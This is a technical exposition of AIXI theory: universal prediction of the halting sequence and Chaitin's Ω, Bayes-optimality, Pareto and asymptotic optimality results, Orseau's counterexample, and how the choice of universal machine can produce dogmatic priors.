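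Surprise is a convenient way to measure this. If M assigns probability p to a symbol and the symbol occurs, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. For example, a fair coin flip predicted with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprises of the symbols in a string x add up to log₂(1/M(x)). For a sequence that a single program prints, such as the digits of π, the total never exceeds the program's length plus a constant.

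The n-th symbol of the halting sequence is 1 if the n-th program in a numbered list of all programs halts, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is limit-computable but not computable. Schmidhuber uses it as the apparent noise in an imagined universe whose other laws are simple. Predicting it correctly amounts to solving the halting problem, so one might expect M to do badly on it.

In fact M does very well. Suppose we know that exactly k of the first n programs halt. Then we can run all n in parallel and wait until k of them have stopped. The rest never will, so we can write down the first n symbols without error. The numbers n and k are therefore enough to determine the whole string. Hutter and Muchnik give the bound 2 log₂ n, plus a constant, for the complexity of a number n. Since k is at most n, the total surprise is at most

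4 log₂ n + constant.

For the first million symbols, this is about 80 bits plus the constant, compared with a million bits for coin flips. Each time M assigns the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the surprise is at least 1 bit, so this happens at most about 80 times plus the constant.

M still doesn't dominate the halting sequence, because each longer stretch needs new values of n and k. If the total surprise stayed bounded, the probability M assigns to longer and longer initial stretches of the sequence would never fall below some positive limit m. Let q be a number slightly below m. From some point on, this probability would be less than 2q, so at any greater length only one continuation could have a probability above q. A program could find that continuation by improving its lower bounds on M until one exceeded q, and so compute the halting sequence. No program can do that,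 so the total surprise grows without limit, but only very slowly.

The digits of Chaitin's number Ω are a much harder case. Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when it reads a program from coin flips:

Ω = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p that halt.

Running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p halts gives a sum that rises towards Ω. Each binary digit of the sum eventually stops changing, so the digits of Ω form a limit-computable sequence.

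If we know the first n digits, which form the number Ωₙ, we can run the same procedure until the sum reaches Ωₙ. Any program of at most n bits that halted later would add at least 2⁻ⁿ, and the sum would exceed Ω. So all programs of at most n bits that ever halt have already done so, and we can find the first string that none of them printed. This string has a complexity of more than n bits, yet we calculated it from n digits and a fixed procedure. The n digits must then have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

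A theorem of Levin's that Hutter cites implies that M assigns the first n digits of Ω a probability of at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. The total surprise is n bits, to within a constant, so in the long run M predicts Ω no better than it predicts coin flips.

The difference shows in the winnings of a gambler who uses M's predictions to bet at even odds. In each round, the gambler bets on each symbol the share of capital equal to the probability M assigns it, and gives away the share corresponding to M's missing probability. A correct symbol returns twice its stake, so after n rounds the initial capital has been multiplied by 2ⁿ · M(x). On the halting sequence, a million rounds multiply the capital by at least 2^(999,920 − c) for some constant c, while on the digits of Ω it never exceeds a fixed multiple of the initial amount, however many rounds are played.

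The two sequences nevertheless contain nearly the same information. The first n digits of Ω determine which of the roughly 2ⁿ programs of up to n bits halt. The halting sequence spreads those n bits over about 2ⁿ symbols, so nearly every symbol is predictable, whereas each digit of Ω carries a full bit.

Schmidhuber's larger mixture copes with both. A machine whose output may move up in the dictionary can start with all zeros and change a 0 to a 1 when the corresponding program halts. It can also print its current lower bound on Ω and update it. One finite program therefore produces the entire sequence in each case, and the total surprise stays bounded:

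| Sequence | Total surprise under M after n symbols | Under Schmidhuber's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of π | bounded | bounded |
| Halting sequence | grows without limit, at most 4 log₂ n + constant | bounded |
| Digits of Ω | n, up to a constant | bounded |
| Fair coin flips | n, up to a constant | n, up to a constant |

This mixture also has gaps in its coverage, as Hutter's table implies. Schmidhuber constructs strings that have short descriptions on machines that can revise their output without restriction, but which his more limited machines cannot compress.

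### The physical assumption

Hutter writes that assuming the true distribution belongs to the class is "not a serious constraint" if the class includes all computable distributions. This amounts to assuming that a program can compute the probabilities of everything the agent may perceive, which is a claim about the world that no theorem supports.

AIXI's class includes environments in which events are truly random. Schmidhuber contrasts Solomonoff's assumption, which allows such randomness, with a stronger one he attributes to Konrad Zuse, that a deterministic computation produces the universe itself, for instance on a grid of simple cells. If Zuse is right, even radioactive decay only looks random.

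One objection is that physics uses real numbers, almost all of which are incomputable. Schmidhuber quotes Stephen Hawking, who saw no reason to give up continuum theories that had been so successful. Schmidhuber replies that physicists have only ever manipulated finite strings of symbols, and that nobody has shown that explaining anything requires incomputable quantities. This argument from parsimony is a reason to prefer computable theories while they work, but it is not evidence that the world is computable.

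For physical constants, the answer matters less than one might think. Consider a coin that lands heads with an incomputable probability θ. The measure that describes it is incomputable and therefore outside the class. But the class contains a predictor that starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. After n flips with k heads, it gives the observed sequence the probability

1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k)),

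where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k heads among n flips. This is never less than the true probability divided by n + 1. M dominates this predictor, so not knowing θ costs at most log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant for a million flips. The agent learns the frequency of heads well enough, whether or not a program can compute it.

The exclusion matters more where the percepts carry incomputable information. Imagine a box that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts. How well AIXI's mixture can predict the answers depends on the questions. If the agent asks about all programs in order, the answers form the halting sequence, and the mixture soon predicts almost all of them. But the agent can also run a binary search for Ω, asking whether it is greater than 1/2, then whether it is greater than 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first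 answer, and so on. Each of these is a question about halting, since a program can compute increasing lower bounds on Ω and halt when one exceeds the fraction. The answers are the binary digits of Ω, which the mixture predicts no better than coin flips.

An agent in such a world could not easily discover that its assumption was wrong. Schmidhuber concedes that the same problem affects his own, more general priors, because some patterns that a program can approach in the limit cannot be shown to be non-random within any computable time. If the noise in our universe came from Ω, it would pass every computable test for randomness.

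The class also leaves out some environments that need no exotic physics. For example, it excludes an opponent who plays exactly as AIXI would, because AIXI's policy is not computable.

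## What kinds of optimality have been proved for AIXI?

If the true environment μ belongs to AIXI's class, ξ dominates μ, and several theorems about AIXI's performance follow. The example of the two buttons described earlier shows that AIXI cannot get the highest possible reward in every environment, so the theorems establish weaker properties, one of which holds for every agent.

### The highest average under the prior

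Let V(π, ν) be the value of policy π in environment ν, from the start. Because ξ is a weighted sum of environments, the expected reward under ξ is the same weighted sum of expected rewards:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises the left-hand side, so it also maximises the right-hand side, the average value over all environments in the class, weighted by the prior. This is Bayes-optimality, which Genewein and colleagues call the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents can earn more in particular environments, but none earns more on average under the prior.

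In the earlier example, action α always gives a reward of 1/2, while β always gives 1 in environment B and 0 in environment A. With a lifetime of 10 steps and a weight of 0.2 for B, trying β first earns 5.6 on average, against 5 for always playing α, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries β. If it is in A, it earns 4.5, less than the 5 earned by an agent that never tries β.

The same holds from any later history, with the updated weights in place of the original ones. Leike points out that a Bayes-optimal agent that reaches a history will still follow the plan it had made for that history, provided that the discounting scheme stays consistent over time.

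Every agent that maximises expected reward under some prior is Bayes-optimal for that prior, however odd it is. Bayes-optimality is therefore informative only to the extent that the prior is reasonable.

### Learning the value of its own policy

AIXI also learns to predict correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring. Leike proves that for every environment μ in the class and every policy π,

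V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0,

where both values are measured from the history reached at step t, and t grows without limit. The convergence happens with probability 1 when π acts in μ. This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter's 2005 book contains a weaker version, in which only the expected difference goes to zero.

In the earlier example, a lever brings a reward with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose that 0.9 is correct and starts with weight 0.2. The agent first estimates the value of pulling the lever forever as 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the first three pulls all bring a reward, the estimate rises to 0.65, then 0.86, then 0.896, close to the true value of 0.9.

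The proof starts from dominance. Let z be the probability that ξ gives to the percepts so far, divided by the probability that μ gives them. It then takes three steps:

1. Dominance means that z never falls below w(μ), the weight of the true environment in the mixture.
2. On average, z doesn't rise. To find its expected next value, we multiply each possible new ratio by the probability of that percept under μ. The μ-probabilities cancel, and what remains is the current z times the sum of ξ's predictions for the next percept, which is at most 1.
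3. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average settles at a finite limit with probability 1, by a standard theorem on such processes (the martingale convergence theorem). By step 1, this limit isn't zero.

Once further percepts hardly change z, the mixture ξ and the true environment μ must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever follows, however far ahead. A value is an average of quantities between 0 and 1, so the two values can't differ by more than the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any future event.

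The theorem compares a policy's estimated value with its true value. It applies to AIXI's policy, and also to a policy that picks actions at random or never does anything. It doesn't compare V(π, μ) with the best value available in μ, so it holds even for the agent that never tries β. Leike explains that if the agent underestimates another policy, it may never follow that policy and never discover the mistake.

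### When a mixture policy approaches the optimum

Guarantees that compare an agent's value with the best available value require a condition on the class of environments. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter assigns a positive weight to each member of any finite or countable class and studies the agent that is Bayes-optimal for the resulting mixture. AIXI is the special case where the class contains all lower semicomputable environments.

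A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the optimum in every one of them as the lifetime m grows. The policy may depend on m. Hutter proves that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing.

The proof is short. Let L(π, ν) be the average reward per step that policy π loses in environment ν compared with the optimal policy there. Let π̃ be self-optimizing and let B be the Bayes-optimal policy. Then

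w(μ) · L(B, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(B, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(π̃, ν).

The first inequality holds because losses are never negative, so one term can't exceed the whole sum. The second holds because B has the highest weighted average value and therefore the lowest weighted average loss. As m grows, π̃'s loss in each environment goes to zero, and so does the weighted sum of its losses. This is true even for an infinite class, because no loss exceeds 1 and the environments outside a large enough finite subset have as little total weight as we like. Dividing by w(μ) shows that B's loss in the true environment also goes to zero.

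Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. His condition is weaker than the form of ergodicity described earlier because it requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often. A simple self-optimizing policy for this class, given a lifetime of m steps, acts at random for the first m^(2/3) steps and counts how often each action leads from one state to another. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. With a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total, and the errors in the estimated probabilities are also about 1 per cent, apart from constants that depend on the environment. In general, both the fraction of time spent exploring and the estimation errors shrink in proportion to m^(−1/3).

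For a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimum at least at this rate, but the bound on its loss is larger by a factor of 1/w(μ). If the true environment has weight 1/100, the lifetime must be 100³, or a million, times as long for the bound to be as low as the simple policy's. The agent may do much better than the bound. Still, a proof that it approaches the optimum as its lifetime grows without limit can hold even if the guarantee is useless for any realistic lifetime.

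Ergodic processes include classification tasks, sequences of independent draws from a fixed distribution, and bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown chances of a reward. Hutter lists some classes outside this group that also admit self-optimizing policies, such as repeated games, prediction problems and certain partially observable processes. In all these classes, the agent can learn what it needs to know, and the reward it loses in doing so becomes negligible over a long life.

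The average-reward theorem describes a series of agents, each built for a particular lifetime, rather than one agent that improves as it ages. Hutter calls this unattractive and proves a second version for discounted rewards, where a single policy acts forever and its value is measured from the history it has reached. The proof again uses the ratio z, this time to show that the weight of the true environment doesn't shrink to zero as the agent updates its beliefs.

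For ergodic Markov decision processes, the second version also requires the agent to look further and further ahead. The ratio of each discount weight to the one before must approach 1, which is true of weights that fall as 1/k² but not of geometric discounting. The reason is that exploration uses up discount weight. With γ = 0.9, ten exploratory steps use up 65 per cent of the remaining weight, whenever they occur. With weights of 1/k², ten steps use up about 1 per cent at step 1,000 and 0.01 per cent at step 100,000.

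Leike writes that the theorem has been "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's 2005 book isn't explicit about how the histories arise. The 2002 paper allows arbitrary past actions, but the conclusion holds only for action histories that satisfy the condition. AIXI's actions are hard to characterise in advance, so in practice one has to prove the condition for every possible sequence of past actions.

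### Heaven and hell

The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the theorem's condition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the first action leads either to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, or to hell, where it is 0 forever. If action α leads to heaven and action β to hell in one such environment, and the reverse is true in another, no policy can be self-optimizing in both.

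Suppose a policy's first action is α with probability p. Its average reward is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, while the optimum in both is 1. The two losses, 1 − p and p, add to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. This holds for every policy and every lifetime, so no policy is self-optimizing for a class that contains both environments. AIXI's class contains both because each has a very short program.

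The agent fails because it must make the only choice that matters before it has any evidence, not because of how AIXI learns. After the first percept, an agent that knows it is in one of these two environments also knows which one, and from then on it predicts every reward correctly. On-policy value convergence therefore holds even in hell.

The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI when the true environment μ is harmless, such as a bandit. The bound on the loss in μ includes the losses of π̃ in every environment in the mixture. AIXI's mixture includes heaven and hell whatever μ is, so the bound doesn't go to zero. An agent whose prior contains only ergodic Markov decision processes has a guarantee in these processes that AIXI lacks, and some choices of universal machine make AIXI fail in them.

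The heaven-and-hell example rules out asymptotic optimality only when value is averaged over the agent's whole lifetime. If we measure value from the history the agent has reached, an agent in hell is acting optimally, because 0 is the best value available from there. A policy could therefore lose all future reward with its first action and still be asymptotically optimal in this sense.

### Pareto optimality

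Hutter's 2002 paper also proves that Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal, and this result needs no condition on the class of environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Any policy that beat the Bayes-optimal one in this way would have a higher weighted average value, since all weights are positive, but the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, so it is also Pareto optimal.

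In a small class, this property does exclude some bad policies. The table shows the total reward over ten steps in environments A and B from above. "Try β" again means staying with β if it gives a reward and otherwise going back to α. In environment C, every step gives a reward of 1 if the first action is α and 0 if it is β.

| Policy | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
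| Play α throughout | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Try β at once | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Play α once, then try β | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

If the class contains only A and B, the last policy isn't Pareto optimal, because trying β immediately earns as much in A and more in B. If C is added to the class, trying β immediately no longer dominates the last policy, which does far better in C.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy π had a rival that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history h that both can reach, at a step when rewards still count. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which returns the percepts in h whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever,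 and otherwise a reward of 0 forever. The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. For example, if the policies first differ at step 5 and γ = 0.9, π's value is higher than its rival's by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The buddy environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random, by rewarding an action that π takes with higher probability than the rival policy does. The construction needs only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is trivial even for environment classes much smaller than AIXI's.

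A policy that always takes the same action is thus as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Hutter had presented Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, which it is, but in this class every agent meets it.

Hutter also proves a stricter property, balanced Pareto optimality, which accounts for trade-offs between environments. If another policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal one in some environments and better in others, its weighted gains can't exceed its weighted losses. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, replacing "try β at once" with "play α throughout" gains 0.5 in A and loses 5 in B, so the weighted gain is 0.4 and the weighted loss is 1.

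This property does distinguish between policies, but its strength depends on the weights. If a rival policy does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss times the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. If the second environment's shortest program is 20 bits longer, this ratio is about a million. Balanced Pareto optimality therefore doesn't rule out a rival that loses a millionth of the attainable value in the simpler environment but gets nearly the maximum in the more complex one, where AIXI gets almost nothing.

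### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence built on the same weighted average. They had collected definitions of intelligence from many academic fields and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the notation used here, the intelligence of a policy π is

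Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

Legg and Hutter measured an agent's intelligence by summing its value over computable probability measures ν, with weights of 2^(−K(ν)). Leike uses AIXI's full class of environments with discounting, which makes the sum equal to V(π, ξ), the quantity that AIXI maximises. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent by definition. Leike shows that maximal intelligence and balanced Pareto optimality are the same property, so saying that AIXI has either one adds nothing to saying that it is Bayes-optimal.

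Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The lowest score belongs to an agent that plans as AIXI does but minimises its expected reward. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other.

No computable policy attains the maximum, but computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. An agent can therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI by looking up AIXI's first 44 actions in a table and repeating one fixed action after that. Even with only two possible percepts, the table needs about 18 trillion entries, and the proof shows that the table exists but not how to fill it in.

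All scores depend on the universal machine that determines the weights, and AIXI itself scores close to 0 if that machine is chosen unfavourably. A single environment can also dominate the result. For example, Leike and Hutter give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action leads to heaven or hell. Every policy that always starts with the same action then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, almost regardless of how well it can perform in other environments.

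In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use the measure to describe how machine intelligence might develop beyond the human level. They place three points on a continuous scale: a system with roughly the abilities of a median human on most cognitive tasks, a superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, and AIXI as the endpoint. They don't assign scores to the first two, and they say they aren't using the measure literally.

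They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would first give it the model's training data. Even then, a more specialised system might do better on particular benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to outperform it only when the set of tasks is broad enough. They acknowledge the objection that performance averaged over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. One could restrict the measure to tasks of human interest, but a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

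### The claim of asymptotic optimality

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber called AIXI the "first general, asymptotically optimal reinforcement learner" and cited Hutter's papers of 2001 and 2002. The 2001 paper shows that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This result can't support the claim, because an agent can predict correctly along its own path and still act suboptimally, like the agent that never tries β.

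The claim must therefore rest on the self-optimizing theorem from 2002. Schmidhuber stated that theorem correctly three sections earlier, including the condition that the class admit self-optimizing policies. Some paragraphs after the claim, he also touches on the requirement that the agent look further and further ahead, writing that AIXI's horizon should grow with its age instead of following the usual exponential discounting. But where he calls AIXI asymptotically optimal, he omits the condition on the class, and his next sentence applies AIXI to all computable probability distributions. That class includes heaven and hell, so the claim doesn't follow from the theorem.

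In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal even in the more lenient sense, which only requires an agent's value to approach the best value available from the history it has reached. Hutter's theorem had left this question open.

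## Does AIXI learn to act optimally in every computable environment?

AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment, whichever universal prior it uses. Orseau proved that for each such prior there is a computable environment in which AIXI eventually receives only half of the attainable reward. The proof rules out three versions of asymptotic optimality.

### Strong, weak and in mean

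Let Δₜ be the gap at step t, which is the best value available from the history the agent has reached minus the value of its own policy from there. The gap always lies between 0 and 1. For a given class, a policy is asymptotically optimal

- **strongly**, if in every environment Δₜ → 0 with probability 1;
- **weakly**, if in every environment the running average (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1;
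- **in mean**, if in every environment the expected gap E[Δₜ] → 0.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an equivalent form of the third version. Because the gap is bounded and never negative, its expected value goes to zero if and only if, for every positive ε, the probability of a gap larger than ε goes to zero.

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose the gap is 1/2 at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise. After a million steps the average gap is 0.0000035, so the policy meets the weak criterion in this environment. It fails the other two because the gap keeps returning to 1/2 at steps known in advance.

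The opposite case arises when time is divided into blocks, each about as long as everything before it, and the gap is 1 throughout the n-th block with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently of the other blocks. The expected gap goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 the gap is 1 in infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each of those blocks the running average is at least about 1/2.

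Both weaker versions therefore allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Leike explains that optimality in mean requires the probability of such mistakes to go to zero, while weak optimality requires the share of time spent on them to go to zero.

Hutter expected AIXI to meet at least one of these standards. He called it "universally optimal" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that he conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the conjecture as being about strong optimality. Orseau's environment refutes both versions.

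### The environment that defeats AIXI

Leike's thesis gives a short version of Orseau's proof. The agent has two actions. In environment μ, action β gives a reward of 1/2 and changes nothing else. Action α starts a detour in which the agent gets no reward, whatever it does, before returning to where it started.

A detour that begins at step t lasts just long enough that the steps after it carry less than 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, this takes 44 steps at t = 100, 66 at t = 1,000 and 132 at t = 1,000,000. The best policy in μ is to play β forever, which has value 1/2.

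Suppose that AIXI, acting in μ, started infinitely many detours. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Whenever AIXI starts a detour at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, because nearly all the weight falls on steps without reward.
2. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own value approaches the true value. At the start of late detours, the estimate must therefore be close to 0.
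3. The estimate can't be close to 0. The environment μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least the initial w(μ). Playing β forever would earn 1/2 in μ, and AIXI's plan has at least as high an estimated value as that alternative. The estimate is therefore at least w(μ)/2.

For example, let w(μ) be 2⁻²⁰. The estimate then never falls below 2⁻²¹ (about one in two million). From about step 4 million on, the true value at the start of a detour is less than 2⁻²². Each further detour would mean that AIXI overestimates its own value by at least 2⁻²², and by the convergence theorem, such an error can occur only finitely often.

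So AIXI starts a last detour, and from some step t₀ on it plays only β. This is the right choice in μ. Now consider a second environment ν that is identical to μ until t₀, but in which α gives a reward of 1 every time from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it takes the same actions. It earns 1/2 forever where it could earn 1. The environment ν is computable, because its program is the program for μ with the number t₀ added.

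From t₀ on, the gap is exactly 1/2 at every step, so its running average and expected value also tend to 1/2. AIXI therefore fails all three definitions. Changing the prior may change t₀, but it doesn't prevent the construction. Leike states the theorem for every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments.

AIXI stops exploring because the weights in its mixture have a finite sum. For every k, the mixture contains an environment in which α starts to give reward at step k. A fruitless detour rules out the environments where this change should already have happened, but not those where it is still to come. The weights sum to at most 1, so the total weight of the environments that change after step t shrinks toward zero as t grows. The loss from a detour doesn't shrink in the same way, because each detour gives up almost all the reward AIXI could have collected within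 its horizon. Eventually the expected gain falls below the loss and stays there. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

In the earlier two-action example, a larger starting weight on the better environment would have made the agent explore, but here no fixed set of weights is enough. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

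### What other agents can and cannot achieve

AIXI shares part of this failure with other deterministic policies. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments.

The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. If γ = 0.9, the next three steps carry 27 per cent of the remaining discount weight, so an agent about to play down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.729 × 0.5, or about 0.36, while always playing up has a value of 0.5. A strongly optimal policy can fall short by this much only finitely often, so after some step T it never plays down three times in a row.

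The second environment is the same until T. After that, playing down still gives 0 for the first two consecutive steps, but then gives 1 for as long as the run continues. The policy never receives that 1, so its value stays at or below 0.5. Playing down forever has value 0.9² = 0.81, so the gap is at least 0.31 at every step after T. For other discounts, Lattimore and Hutter replace the three steps with a stretch that carries just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight, and the gap is always at least 1/4.

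A strongly optimal agent must eventually go long stretches without exploring, and during these the environment can change without the agent noticing. Leike emphasises that this argument covers only deterministic policies. An agent that explores at random may have no fixed step T after which it is certain to have stopped. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent with a bounded horizon that achieves strong optimality.

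Whether a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal depends on the discount. Lattimore and Hutter show that none can be when the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). Under this discount, half of the weight remaining at step t lies in the next t steps, so properly investigating a possible change takes about as long as the agent has already been running.

In the first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Whenever the agent plays down from some step t to step 2t, its value averaged over all steps so far is at least 1/64 below the optimum. A weakly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop doing this. In the second environment, down gives a reward of 1, but only after the agent has played down from t to 2t for some t later than that point. Playing down forever has a value of at least 5/8 there, but the agent never gets more than 1/2, so from some step on its value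 is at least 1/8 below the optimum.

With geometric discounting the horizon is constant, so the agent can explore in bursts that are long enough to detect any change and still rare enough to take up a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter proved that weakly optimal policies exist in this case. Later results by Lattimore, which Leike reports, place the boundary at horizons that grow in proportion to the agent's age:

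| Discount weight γₖ | Steps that carry 99% of the remaining weight, at step 10,000 | The same at step 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵏ | 44 | 44 | yes |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 940 | about 9,200 | yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | about 990,000 | about 99 million | no |

Discount weights that fall as 1/k² produce a growing horizon, which helps a Bayesian agent in ergodic Markov decision processes. In the class of all computable environments, however, these weights make even weak optimality unattainable for deterministic agents. The discount in the middle row of the table avoids both problems because its horizon grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age.

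The difficulty remains without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter also consider environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the agent can maximise the undiscounted sum. They write that all the negative results still hold in this setting, but the positive one does not.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any discount. For any such policy, one can write a program that predicts its next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy receives no reward in this environment, where the best value is always 1. The argument fails for AIXI only because its policy is incomputable, which makes the corresponding environment incomputable too. Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this result very damaging in practice, since it involves a single harmful environment about as complex as the policy itself, and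 the world doesn't generally appear to be adversarial. They are more concerned about environments that contain another learning agent.

No deterministic agent is strongly optimal, so Orseau's theorem does not show that AIXI is worse than other deterministic agents in that respect. AIXI also fails to be weakly optimal under geometric discounting, which is a real shortcoming because other agents achieve it.

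### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's environment is contrived, as it has to change just after AIXI stops checking. But Leike and Hutter found that even in more ordinary settings, such as bandits, Markov decision processes and sequence prediction, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed without further assumptions about the universal machine.

Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π, however bad. Let ρ be an environment that returns percepts with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, ρ gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can approach ρ from below because it can do so for ξ and can check each action against π, so ρ belongs to AIXI's class. In the version from Leike's thesis, the new mixture is

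ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ.

Since ξ gives every environment in the class a positive weight, ξ′ does too. It is as universal as ξ, and an agent that maximises expected reward under ξ′ is formally an AIXI.

Suppose this agent has followed π so far. Both parts of the mixture gave its percepts the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at ε and 1 − ε. The agent then compares two options:

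- If it continues with π, both parts predict the same rewards, so the estimated value is V(π, ξ).
- If it deviates, ρ contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most 1, so the estimated value is at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε.

As long as V(π, ξ) is greater than ε, the agent therefore does exactly what π would do.

For example, let ε be 0.01, and let π be the policy of always pulling the left of two levers. In the true environment, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull and the right one gives 1. The agent soon estimates the value of staying with the left lever at about 0.5. It estimates the value of trying the right one at no more than 0.01, so it stays with the left. After a million pulls, ρ still has a weight of 0.99, because the agent could refute it only by pulling the right lever.

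The agent abandons π only if π's estimated value falls to 0.01 or less, when the agent has little reward to lose by switching. A trainer could try to cause this by withholding all reward. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" and notes that such training might fail if ε is small enough, because an occasional accidental reward would keep the estimate above the threshold.

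In a bandit, this prior can keep AIXI on any lever with a positive expected reward, and in a Markov decision process it can keep AIXI in any rewarding loop. In a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, if π is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

The problem can also arise with environment classes smaller than AIXI's. A Bayesian agent whose prior contains only ergodic Markov decision processes can't believe in a permanent hell, because every such process has a way back. But Leike notes that a similar dogmatic prior still works if the horizon is bounded, because a long enough stretch without reward then counts almost as much as a permanent hell.

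### Why the universal machine matters for action

A prior of the form 2^(−K(ν)) depends on the universal machine, so a dogmatic prior corresponds to an unusual machine U′ on which ρ has a very short program. U′ can still run every program that an ordinary machine U can, but those programs need a prefix of about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for ε = 10⁻⁶.

In prediction, a few extra bits raise the error bound only slightly. The next symbol arrives regardless of the prediction, so an environment with too much initial weight loses that weight when its predictions are wrong.

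An agent that avoids an action because ρ makes it look disastrous never gets the evidence that would correct this mistake. In the two-lever example, 7 bits cause AIXI to lose half of its reward at every step, forever. This is why AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem for prediction, under which changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Let the two actions be 0 and 1. The machine U′ first reads m extra bits from its program, one for each step. It runs the rest of the program as U would, except that it swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step whose extra bit is 1. With a lifetime of one step, every program that rewards action 1 has a counterpart of equal length that rewards action 0. The same happens at each of the m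 steps, so all policies have the same expected reward. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This second case is less troubling because the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, it has to be designed for one particular lifetime, and the theorem no longer holds if the lifetime increases. Leike and Hutter add that prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m steps.

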